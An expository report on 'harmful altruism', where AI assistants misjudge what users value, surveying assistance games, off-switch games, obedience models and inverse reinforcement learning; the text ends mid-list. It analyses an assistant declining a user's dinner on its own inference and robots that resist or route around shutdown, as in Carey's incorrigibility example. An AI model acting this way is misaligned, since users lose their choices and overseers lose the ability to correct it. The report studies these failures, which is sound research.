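# Harmful altruism in AI: when an assistant misjudges what others value

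## How help can harm the person it is meant for

An AI assistant works from an estimate of what the person it is helping wants. Nobody spells out everything they care about, so the assistant fills the gaps from earlier requests, habits and messages, or from what people in general tend to want. If the estimate is wrong, competent help can leave the person worse off than no help. Harmful altruism is action taken for another's sake that harms them, or others, because the helper misjudged what they value. Parents, doctors and governments faced this problem long before it arose in software, and much of the vocabulary for it comes from philosophy and economics.

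Suppose a user lets an AI assistant manage her calendar. She has told colleagues for three weeks that she is exhausted and has cancelled two evenings out. Then an old friend invites her to dinner on Thursday and mentions leaving the next day to live abroad for good. The assistant infers that she wants rest and declines for her with a polite note. She finds out on Saturday. She would have gone even though she was tired, because it was her last chance to see the friend. The assistant had the relevant facts but misjudged what mattered to her.

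The closest earlier concept is "pathological altruism", which Oakley (2014), in *Concepts and Implications of Altruism Bias and Pathological Altruism*, defines as a sincere attempt to promote someone's welfare that instead does harm an outside observer could reasonably have foreseen. Robert Kurzban, in a reply titled *Pathological Altruism*, objected to including intentions in the definition. Biologists define altruism by the effects of behaviour alone, so they don't need to ask whether a worker ant wants to help her sisters. This report takes a middle course for AI systems and says that an assistant acts for a person's sake when it selects an action because it estimates that the action is good for her. This makes no claim about feelings. The estimate comes from a value model, which is a helper's explicit or implicit estimate of what another agent wants or cares about, together with how sure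 the helper is. A simple robot's value model may be a row of numbers, while a language model's is usually implicit and shows only in what the system does.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) adopts a definition under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Harm therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise, and any claim that an assistant harmed someone needs to specify that alternative. Refusing the invitation harmed the user if the assistant would otherwise have shown it to her, because she would have chosen to go to the dinner. But if the assistant would otherwise have done nothing, and she would never have opened the message, she would have missed the dinner anyway, so the refusal did no harm under this definition.

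### Four ways to be wrong about what she values

"What she values" is ambiguous in ways that matter in practice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) separates six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and moral values. For a single user, most of the trouble comes from confusing what she asks for, what she prefers, what she would endorse on reflection and what is good for her, since an assistant can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

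If the user had said "keep my evenings free" at the start of the month, the refusal did what she asked. An assistant that gets a request wrong has misinterpreted it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several words, and someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content changed.

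A preference is a person's ranking of the options as she currently understands them. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes preferences from values, which are what she really cares about, and from goals, which are strategies for pursuing values. An assistant is wrong about her preference when it mispredicts what she would pick if it showed her the options. Many systems estimate preferences from past choices, but Gabriel points out that choices are reliable evidence only about situations people have actually met. Two cancelled evenings are decent evidence about whether she wants to go to an ordinary dinner, but very little evidence about whether she wants to go to a farewell.

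Preferences can also rest on bad information. Suppose the user had glanced at the subject line and told the assistant to refuse. The assistant would have been right about her preference, but she would still have regretted the result once she heard about the move. The relevant standard is what she would want if she were informed and reasoning well. One reason to care about this standard is that, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor final target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. An adaptive preference is one that a person has fitted to her circumstances, as when someone with few opportunities learns to want little. However, nobody ever observes what the user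 would want if she were fully informed, so a wrong estimate of it is hard to detect.

Welfare is what makes her life go well, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel's examples include health, security, social relationships, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. By this standard, the refusal might have been correct if she was close to collapse. Giving people exactly what they want can also harm their welfare, so harmful altruism includes indulging people as well as overruling them. Oakley describes someone who fetches more painkillers for an addicted brother and covers for him at work. The brother asks for this help and prefers it, but it feeds his addiction.

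Paternalism is interfering with or overriding someone's choice for what the helper believes is that person's good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: the act interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented, and the helper acts only because it believes the act will do her good. She need not object, or even know. The calendar refusal plausibly meets all three, though one could argue that she consented when she handed over the calendar. Whether such an act leaves her better off is only partly an empirical question. If deciding for herself is part of her good, then losing the decision harms her even when the assistant decides well. Askell and colleagues want Claude to attend to a user's long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic", and also to respect her right to decide matters within her own life. They leave the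 balance to the model's judgment, so it again depends on how well the model estimates what she values.

### From observation to effect

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give a compact model of how a helper gets from what it observes to what it does. A person gives a robot orders, some of them mistaken. The robot assumes that the worth of an action a in a situation s is a weighted sum:

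R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

Here φ lists the features of the action, such as hours of sleep or time with friends, and θ gives the weight the person puts on each. She knows θ but the robot does not, so it estimates θ from her orders and takes the action that scores highest under that estimate. How good the result is for her depends on the true θ.

In the calendar case, the messages and cancellations are the observations, "rest matters most this month" is the inferred value, the refusal is the action, and the lost evening is the effect. If the assistant makes a mistake early in this chain, reasoning well in the later steps does not correct it. The value model can contain five kinds of mistake.

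The assistant's list of what she cares about may lack an item or include a false one. If it has no feature for "last chance", it will treat a farewell dinner like any other, however it weights the features it does have. Milli and colleagues found in simulations that robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient robot. Outside simulation, *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) reports that a chatbot suggested studying informatics to a user who had explicitly ruled it out.

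An assistant may identify everything a user values but misjudge how much each thing matters to her. This is the most likely interpretation of the calendar case, where the assistant considers both the user's need for sleep and her fondness for the friend but gives them the wrong relative weight.

The estimate may describe the wrong person, such as a typical user or the system's designer. In projection, a helper uses its own preferences or ideals as the estimate of someone else's. An assistant may also overlook bystanders, the people its help affects other than the person it serves. The friend, who also lost the dinner, is one such bystander.

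An assistant can also act on values that a person no longer holds. The same chatbot study describes an assistant that recommended teaching to someone who had said they no longer wanted to teach. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) lists reasons why it is hard to infer what people want, including that their preferences change, that they act against their own goals, and that they sometimes do not know what their goals are.

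Finally, the helper may be too sure of what someone wants. An assistant that is 60% confident that she wants rest has reason to ask her, but at 99% it has almost none. More data does not always correct this, because the assistant's assumptions about people may be wrong, a problem called misspecification. If it assumes that every cancellation shows a wish for rest, when she sometimes cancels because the host is dull, each new cancellation makes it more confident in the wrong conclusion.

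### What turns an error into harm

A wrong estimate does no harm by itself. If the assistant had only sorted invitations by importance, the same misjudgment would have meant a few seconds of scrolling for the user. It did damage because the assistant could send the refusal, the friend's departure made the loss permanent, and the user had no chance to object in time. If the assistant had drafted the refusal and waited for her approval, she would have seen the error at once. Gabriel quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's general warning from 1960 that anyone who uses a "mechanical agency with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively" had better be quite sure that its purpose is the purpose they really desire.

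A less obvious factor is that picking the option with the highest estimated value favours options the assistant has overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. If three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation one, the highest estimate averages 3/(2√π), or about 0.85. The chosen option is therefore worth that much less than estimated, on average. For thirty options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations. The effect shrinks as the true values lie further apart. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their simulated numbers in 2007, but this pattern held.

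An overrated option may disappoint the user without harming them, since it may still be the best one available. Harm becomes possible when doing nothing is also an option, because the assistant may choose an intervention that is worse. Suppose every available intervention would leave the user one unit worse off than doing nothing, and the assistant's estimates have the same independent error as before. A single intervention would look better than doing nothing about 16% of the time. With ten, at least one would look better about 82% of the time, and the assistant would act. Under these assumptions, an assistant that thinks of more ways to help is more likely to do harm.

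Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation. In the simplest normal case, where true values vary across options with variance τ² and estimates have error variance σ², the correction multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by τ²/(τ² + σ²). Less reliable estimates shrink more toward the average, which can change which option looks best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. One is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each hold 45 but have unreliable labels between 36 and 60. Someone who takes the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than if they had taken the one labeled 50. For the calendar assistant, showing the user the invitation is probably the option with the lower but more reliable estimate.

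The correction works only as well as the helper knows its own error, and overall accuracy does little to guarantee that it does. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates placing refugees in cities to raise employment, in a setting where no placement rule can beat random assignment. The usual evaluation method, which scores a rule with a predictive model's own estimates, still reported gains of about 60%. The paper also proves that such false gains can be arbitrarily large even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data and the rule is evaluated on a separate sample. A model with a small bias on past cases can have a large one on the cases a new rule selects. The flaw is in the evaluation method, and other researchers have since used a sounder one to establish real gains from refugee matching.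 The same problem applies fairly directly to assistants, since one that evaluates its help with the value model that selected the help will tend to find that it helped.

### What harmful altruism is not

Several other failures look similar from outside.

- Flattery serves the user's approval in place of her good, and experiments on assistants measure it separately.
- Hidden bad aims only imitate help, as with Oakley's con artist who collects for a charity and keeps the money.
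- A factual mistake concerns the world and not the person: the assistant might have believed that the dinner fell on a day when she was away.
- Clumsy execution is a good choice badly carried out, such as dropping a friend's statue while helping with a move, another of Oakley's cases.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on harmful altruism comes from five sources. Mathematical models of a machine helping a person whose goal it does not know can show exactly when asking or obeying is better than acting on an estimate of that goal, but only for people who behave as the model assumes. Experiments on human helpers measure how far their guesses are from what recipients actually wanted, but do not measure this error in machines. Tests of how well language models infer what people think and want measure the accuracy of those inferences, not whether a system uses them when it acts. Tests of assistants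 that act can trace a misjudgment through to a decision, though in situations staged by researchers. Records of deployed systems show what happens in ordinary use. For example, *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for cases where an AI system takes actions on a user's behalf that do not express the user's authentic values. Such records seldom include what the user would have chosen or what happened to the user afterwards.

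## Mathematical models of when an assistant should defer

Deference means leaving a decision to the person affected, by asking her, obeying her or accepting her veto. In the calendar case, one question would have saved the dinner. But an assistant that asks about everything is not much use, so its designers need a way to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Since 2016, researchers have built mathematical models for this purpose. The humans in these models are much simpler than real users, but the models show which beliefs lead an assistant to ask and which lead it to go ahead.

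### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the model on which the later work builds. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a robot, and both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human cares about. The game has these parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in
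- A^H and A^R, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T, the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a parameter that fixes what the human cares about
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), the reward that both players receive
- P₀, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

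At the start, θ is drawn at random from P₀, and only the human sees it. At each step, both players observe the state, act, see what the other did and collect the reward. The robot's value model is its probability distribution over θ, which it updates as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two can play optimally even if the robot keeps track of only this distribution and the current state.

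Because the two share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. The paper illustrates this with office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49 and the robot initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If she considered only the value of her own items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that assumes she is doing this concludes that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. So a robot that assumes she always considers only her own items misses some of what she could tell it.

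Such a robot can also become impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, the shape she wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. She places a block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted her shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the other shape would do it half the time. If its prior probability for her shape was b, its new probability is 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Her only other sensible move, a block on top, fits the wrong shape even better, so she has no way to stop a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal.

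Their remedy is a robot that interprets her actions as deliberate signals. If she had wanted the other shape, she could have shown it by placing a block on top, so a block at the side now indicates the first shape. They prove that this resolves the uncertainty in one step for a class of games in which each goal has an action that can distinguish it from the others. Earlier critics worried that the method fails when people are not trying to signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it makes the robot more responsive to the person either way. That seems right for the block example, though a robot that treats every careless action as a signal could make other mistakes.

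### Act, do nothing or ask

The off-switch game is an assistance game about a single decision. In the version in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, and she knows U but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0.

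A rational human approves the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Proposing therefore yields the average of max(U, 0), while the better of the other two options yields only max(average of U, 0). The first quantity can never be smaller than the second. The difference between them, which is what the robot gains by asking, is

min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }

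The first term is the expected good the robot would miss by doing nothing, and the second is the expected harm it would do by acting without permission. If both good and bad outcomes are possible, both terms are positive and the robot does strictly better by asking. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the second term is zero and it gains nothing by asking her.

The robot gains from waiting for the person's answer only if that answer depends on her values. If she flipped a coin, waiting would never beat the better of acting and doing nothing. The paper compares this with lightning, which might also switch a robot off but carries no information about whether its plan was good. In this model, the robot defers to collect evidence, and how much this helps depends on how much it has left to learn about her values and how reliably her answers reflect them.

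### The calendar example in numbers

Suppose the evidence leaves two possibilities. If the user wants to rest, declining the dinner is worth +10 to her. If she would want to see her friend, declining is worth −20. Leaving the invitation alone is worth 0. Suppose also that the correct probability that she wants to rest is 0.7, meaning that seven in ten users with the same messages and cancellations would want to rest.

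Declining without asking is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the assistant asks and she knows what is at stake, she approves the refusal in the first case and blocks it in the second, so asking is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the interruption takes away 0.5, asking is still worth 6.5. Suppose another assistant sees the same evidence but puts the probabilities at 0.99 and 0.01.

| Option | Expected value at 0.7 (correct) | Expected value at 0.99 (overconfident) |
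|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Decline without asking | 1 | 9.7 |
| Ask, at no cost | 7 | 9.9 |
| Ask, at a cost of 0.5 | 6.5 | 9.4 |

The overconfident assistant compares 9.7 with 9.4 and declines. Averaged over such cases, she gets 1 instead of 6.5, a loss of 5.5. The loss comes entirely from the second assistant's overconfidence, since both assistants have the same goal and options, calculate correctly, and agree that she probably wants to rest.

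The assistant should ask rather than act when the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the loss from being wrong, exceeds the loss from asking. If those losses are 20 and 0.5, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure. If her loss from a wrong refusal were only 2, it could act alone once it was 75% sure.

Underconfidence is also harmful. If 0.99 were the correct probability and the assistant believed 0.7, it would ask needlessly and lose 0.3 each time. That is far less than the 5.5 lost through one overconfident refusal, but nineteen such questions would be worse for her than that refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show something similar in simulations where the robot receives a noisy estimate of what the human wants. The value of the game peaks when the robot's uncertainty matches the true uncertainty. Exaggerating the uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait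 but less useful, and the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The table also shows that even the overconfident assistant asks when asking carries no penalty, because asking scores 9.9 and not asking scores 9.7. Overconfidence does harm only when asking carries a penalty, as in this example, or when the assistant doubts her answer.

### When the person can be wrong

The assumption that the human always answers correctly is sometimes clearly false. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler's judgment about it is nearly worthless.

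To handle intermediate cases, they assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes slip, mostly when little is at stake. The human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). When β is near zero she is almost always right, and when it is very large she might as well toss a coin. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from asking becomes

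σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

π′ measures how steeply her chance of approving rises with the action's worth, U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her answers match her interests. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overruling were unrelated to U. When the robot is fairly sure and she is erratic, the second term is larger, and the robot acts alone if μ is positive or shuts itself down if μ is negative.

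Normal distributions fit many decisions badly, including the calendar one, where there are only two possibilities. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive the value of asking for any belief and any rate of error:

p₊ r₊ e₊ + p₋ (1 − r₋) e₋

The action is good with probability p₊ and bad with probability p₋. Its average worth is e₊ when it is good and e₋, a negative number, when it is bad. The user answers correctly with probability r₊ when the action is good and r₋ when it is bad. If the calendar user is right nine times in ten, asking is worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 5.7, or 5.2 after subtracting 0.5 for the interruption, which is far better than the 1 from acting without asking. The assistant should ask as long as her accuracy is above about 58%.

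The same formula gives a very different result for the overconfident assistant, which will ask the user only if it thinks she is right more than 98% of the time, even if asking takes no time or effort. Few people are that accurate when answering prompts on a phone. The assistant will therefore tend to stop consulting her because of occasional mistakes, and so lose its best chance of finding out that it is wrong about what she wants.

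Wängberg and colleagues derive their formula by modelling a person who errs as a rational agent who sometimes has exactly the opposite goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that nobody errs by trying to minimise their own good, and that the robot in this model never learns what the person prefers. The first objection doesn't undermine the formula, which needs only the two error rates. The second is more serious, because the model doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs come from.

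In their own version, the person first sends the robot a set of choices between pairs of options, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot uses these choices to estimate her whole utility function and how uncertain that estimate is. It then implements a new option, keeps the old one or lets her decide. If she never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she can err, the robot defers only when it is uncertain enough about her utility. If messages carry a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who is always right.

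Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred. Three others, which each computed uncertainty in a different way, did defer and made fairly similar decisions. The first result follows from what they had already proved. The second is more useful because it suggests that a rough estimate of uncertainty can provide most of the benefit of an exact one. The paper labels the robot without uncertainty a neural network, but that robot never deferred because it discarded uncertainty, which a neural network need not do.

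People can also look erratic without making any mistake. In the follow-up paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider someone who must choose between two options she cannot rank. She may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will count the reversal as an error. Developers often train chatbots on forced choices like this, asking people which of two answers is better. In these mathematical models, an assistant that overestimates how often people err has less reason to defer to them.

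### When the assistant knows something the person does not

In the models so far, the human knows exactly what the proposed action would do for her. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a good assistant sometimes acts without deferring to her, even when she is perfectly rational.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her operating system is the old version or the new one. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. Running the right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, which is worth −5, and running old code on the new system fails harmlessly, which is worth −1. All four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

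If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, which yields 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst outcome of running old code is mild. Always deferring therefore leaves her worse off in this game.

The paper proves that giving the human more information, or the assistant less, can reduce how often the assistant defers under the best strategy. Simple attempts to encourage deference can therefore backfire. The assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, or if the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed.

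The value of 7 for asking assumed that she knew about her friend's move. Suppose the calendar assistant asks only "Decline dinner on Thursday?" and she is tired enough to agree whatever the occasion. Asking then leads to the same refusal and lowers the value by 0.5, to 0.5, so declining without asking would be better. Her approval doesn't show whether she would still decline if she knew about the move. For asking to be worth 7, the question has to tell her that her friend is leaving for good.

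### Obeying orders with an incomplete model

Obedience is another form of deference. Milli and colleagues, whose weighted-sum model appeared in the previous section, ask whether a robot should simply follow a human's orders. In their model, the human is noisily rational, and at each step the robot either follows her latest order or acts on its current estimate of her weights θ.

They define the autonomy advantage as the average extra reward she gets because the robot makes its own choice:

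E[ R(robot's action) − R(ordered action) ]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so any improvement requires some disobedience. Their first theorem states that, in every round, a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. A correct model includes a correct prior over her weights and a correct account of how she makes mistakes. The reward is linear in the weights θ, so the robot maximizes expected reward by choosing the best action for its average estimate of θ. The ordered action is always one of its options, so the action it picks cannot have a lower expected reward. The robot should obey every order if and only if she is perfectly rational, which agrees with the result from the off-switch game.

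Any robot whose estimate converges to the person's true weights eventually gains the largest possible advantage, and by then it follows her orders only when they are optimal. People who err more have more to gain eventually, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are poorer evidence.

The theorem assumes the model is correct, and the simulations show what can go wrong when it isn't. In each step the robot chose among 10 actions with 10 features each. The researchers drew the features and the human's weights at random from normal distributions and set the noise parameter β at 2. A robot with the right list of features soon beat blind obedience and kept improving. Missing features could make the robot's advantage over blind obedience negative. Irrelevant features did not, and the advantage still converged to the maximum.

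A robot with an unnecessary feature can learn from the user's orders that that feature's weight is about zero, but a robot that lacks a feature has no weight to adjust, so it has to explain the orders in some other way. Suppose the calendar assistant tracks only tiredness and expense, and the user tells it to accept a late, costly farewell dinner. It can conclude that she made a mistake, or that she enjoys being tired and spending money. The first conclusion leads it to override her now, and the second makes its later decisions worse. Extra features had the opposite effect on obedience, making the simulated robots obey more than they would have with a correct list.

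In some cases a robot of this type can't obey. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action never scores higher than both others. If she orders it, perhaps for a reason the features don't capture, the robot will always treat the order as a mistake.

How the robot estimates the weights also matters. If it uses the weights that make the person's past orders most likely, it will follow her first order whenever some set of weights could make that order the best one. Misjudging how error-prone she is doesn't change its actions either, because that mistake rescales all the weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot has neither property. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should for now err toward obedience and longer feature lists, and they suggest an early check for missing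 features. Real people's mistakes are unlikely to follow the noisy-rationality formula, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

### When the error is in the reward function

A robot can be uncertain about a person's values but consider the wrong set of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a programmer's mistake removes the robot's incentive to accept correction.

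A robot that takes orders from a user chooses between a safe action worth 1 to her and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The programmers write the formula correctly in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% they make a sign error, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ, which gives 2 or 54. Both figures are more than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever θ is and whatever the user orders. The fault and θ = 1 occur together in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to her average. The other 95% of cases yield at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever she does.

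Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey. The faulty robot expects more reward from continuing than from stopping. Nothing the human does can change that, because the robot learns only about θ from her behaviour and has no doubt about the reward formula in which θ appears. The earlier theorems offer no protection because they assume that the robot's beliefs about her reward are correct given the evidence, which is not the case when the formula or the prior is wrong.

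Carey concludes that researchers should look for guarantees that rest on weaker assumptions. Ideally, a shutdown command would work as long as one small, carefully verified module worked, even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. Carey tries the simplest version, a robot hard-wired to stop when told. The human can then order the safe action first and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This yields 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can reach its goal by a route on which the command is unavailable, it takes that route and the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not reliably fix this. A large reward makes even sound robots shut down and accomplish nothing. With a reward equal to whatever the robot expects to gain by carrying on, the outcome depends on whether the detour has a slight disadvantage or a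 slight advantage.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give three conditions for a weaker guarantee. The system must shut down whenever the person tells it to. The person must be vigilant, meaning that she gives the command whenever she would expect, given what she knows, to be better off stopping the system. Shutting down must also leave her no worse off than a neutral baseline, since otherwise the system could protect itself by becoming indispensable. They prove that when all three conditions hold, the system does her no harm on average, even if its model of her values is wrong. However, the last two conditions depend on what is actually good for her, so a designer cannot check them without knowing something about her values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects.

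Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where assistance games originated. The objection is that a system that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to defer once it has learned all it can. In the calendar example, this happens when the assistant passes 97.5%.

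If the assistant is sure because it has learned what she wants, she loses nothing when it stops asking, but if its confidence comes from misspecification, it will stop asking just when she most needs it to ask. One possible reply is that the assistant should also doubt its own assumptions. Carey agrees in principle that a system uncertain about everything that could matter would be safe, but argues that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Any real system will have to leave some possibilities out, and its designers may not know which of them matter. The objection is therefore strongest against a system whose reasons for confidence nobody can inspect.

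### What the models cannot show about language models

These results concern an assistant that holds explicit probabilities about a person's values and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Any such probabilities in a language model are implicit, and the theorems give no reason to think the model acts on them consistently. The theorems also assume that the assistant's only aim is the person's good, so they cannot confirm that training has given a model this aim.

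The models also simplify people, assuming that they know what they value and that their values stay the same. Most of the off-switch papers model a single decision and assume that answering takes no effort. The signalling version assumes that both sides start from the same known distribution over possible preferences, which Benavoli and colleagues admit is unlikely to hold in practice. Several of these assumptions fail for a user who is exhausted this month, unsure what she wants and tired of notifications.

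Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, come closest to applying the theory to language models. In their version of the assistance game, θ is a description of the user's intent in ordinary language. Because the game can't be solved exactly, they use a language model to propose several possible intents, score how well each fits the conversation, simulate the user's answers to possible questions and estimate how good each action would be. The assistant asks a question if the estimated value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than that of acting.

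This makes the theory usable, but every number in the calendar calculation is then a language model's guess, including the 0.7. Another language model played the user in the experiments, so the results do not show how well the guesses would fit real people. The experiments also tested ordinary reasoning agents without the explicit calculation. As their reasoning effort increased, these agents asked for fewer clarifications. That would be fine if the extra reasoning had settled what the user meant, but the agents also did not adapt well to whether a question was worth asking. This counts against the idea that a language model will defer the right amount simply by thinking for longer.

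## Why behaviour is an unreliable guide to values

The models of deference start with an assistant that already has beliefs about what a person values. In practice, those beliefs come mostly from watching what the person does. But a person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they make decisions, and an observer sees only the behaviour. An assistant that is wrong about how people make decisions can therefore be wrong about what they want, however many of their choices it records.

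### Working back from choices

Inferring values from choices is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse problem starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it. This requires a rule connecting the two, and the usual rule is noisy rationality. If a person with values θ can expect a total worth of Q(a; θ) from option a, the probability that she picks it is

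P(a | θ) = e^(β·Q(a; θ)) / Σ_b e^(β·Q(b; θ))

where the sum runs over every option b open to her. This extends the off-switch formula to any number of options, except that β is now one divided by the earlier β, so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

An observer starts with a probability for each possible set of values θ. After each choice a, it multiplies each probability by P(a | θ), the probability of that choice under those values, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the rule describes her correctly, the observer gradually learns her values from her choices, except for differences that don't affect her behaviour.

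### Two students who behave identically

Suppose a student has to choose between an evening out and revising for an exam, which she will pass only if she revises. The evening is worth 4 to her and passing is worth 10. But when she decides, she counts anything in the future at only 0.3 of its worth, so passing counts for only 3. If she is noisily rational about these two weights, with β = 1, she goes out before about 73% of her exams.

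A second student doesn't discount the future at all, but passing really is worth only 3 to her. Like the first, she compares 4 with 3 and goes out 73% of the time. An observer couldn't tell the two students apart from a record of these evenings, however long it was.

An assistant that assumes people don't discount the future is right about the second student but badly wrong about the first. Suppose it starts out 99% sure that passing is worth 10 to the first student, with a 1% chance that it is worth 3. Someone who valued the exam at 10 and didn't discount it would go out only about once in 400 times. After she goes out once, the assistant's confidence in the true value falls from 99% to 25%, and after she goes out twice in a row, it is about 0.1%. The assistant then books more evenings out for her, and each one leaves her worse off by 10 − 4 = 6.

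An assistant that assumes everyone discounts by 0.3 makes the opposite mistake with the second student. It concludes that she values passing at 10, so it cancels evenings she wants and leaves her worse off by 4 − 3 = 1 each time.

If the assistant doesn't know which student it is helping, the unequal losses favour cancelling unless it is at least 86% sure that she doesn't discount. Cancelling would then be paternalism based on a guess. Asking her on the evening itself doesn't help, because both students would usually say that they want to go out. Asking worked in the off-switch game because the person's answer reflected her values, but here the first student's answer also reflects her short-sightedness.

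### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither more varied observations nor a preference for simple explanations is enough to tell the students apart. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) fits her if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so collecting more data can't help.

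Every reward function R is compatible with a person's behaviour π, because there is a planner (a process that turns values into behaviour) that ignores R and outputs π regardless. Her behaviour therefore rules out no values unless the observer knows something about her planner. An assistant in this position can't protect itself by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

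Scientists often face many explanations that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Any pair that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce π, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

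- She wants nothing, and her planner produces her usual behaviour anyway.
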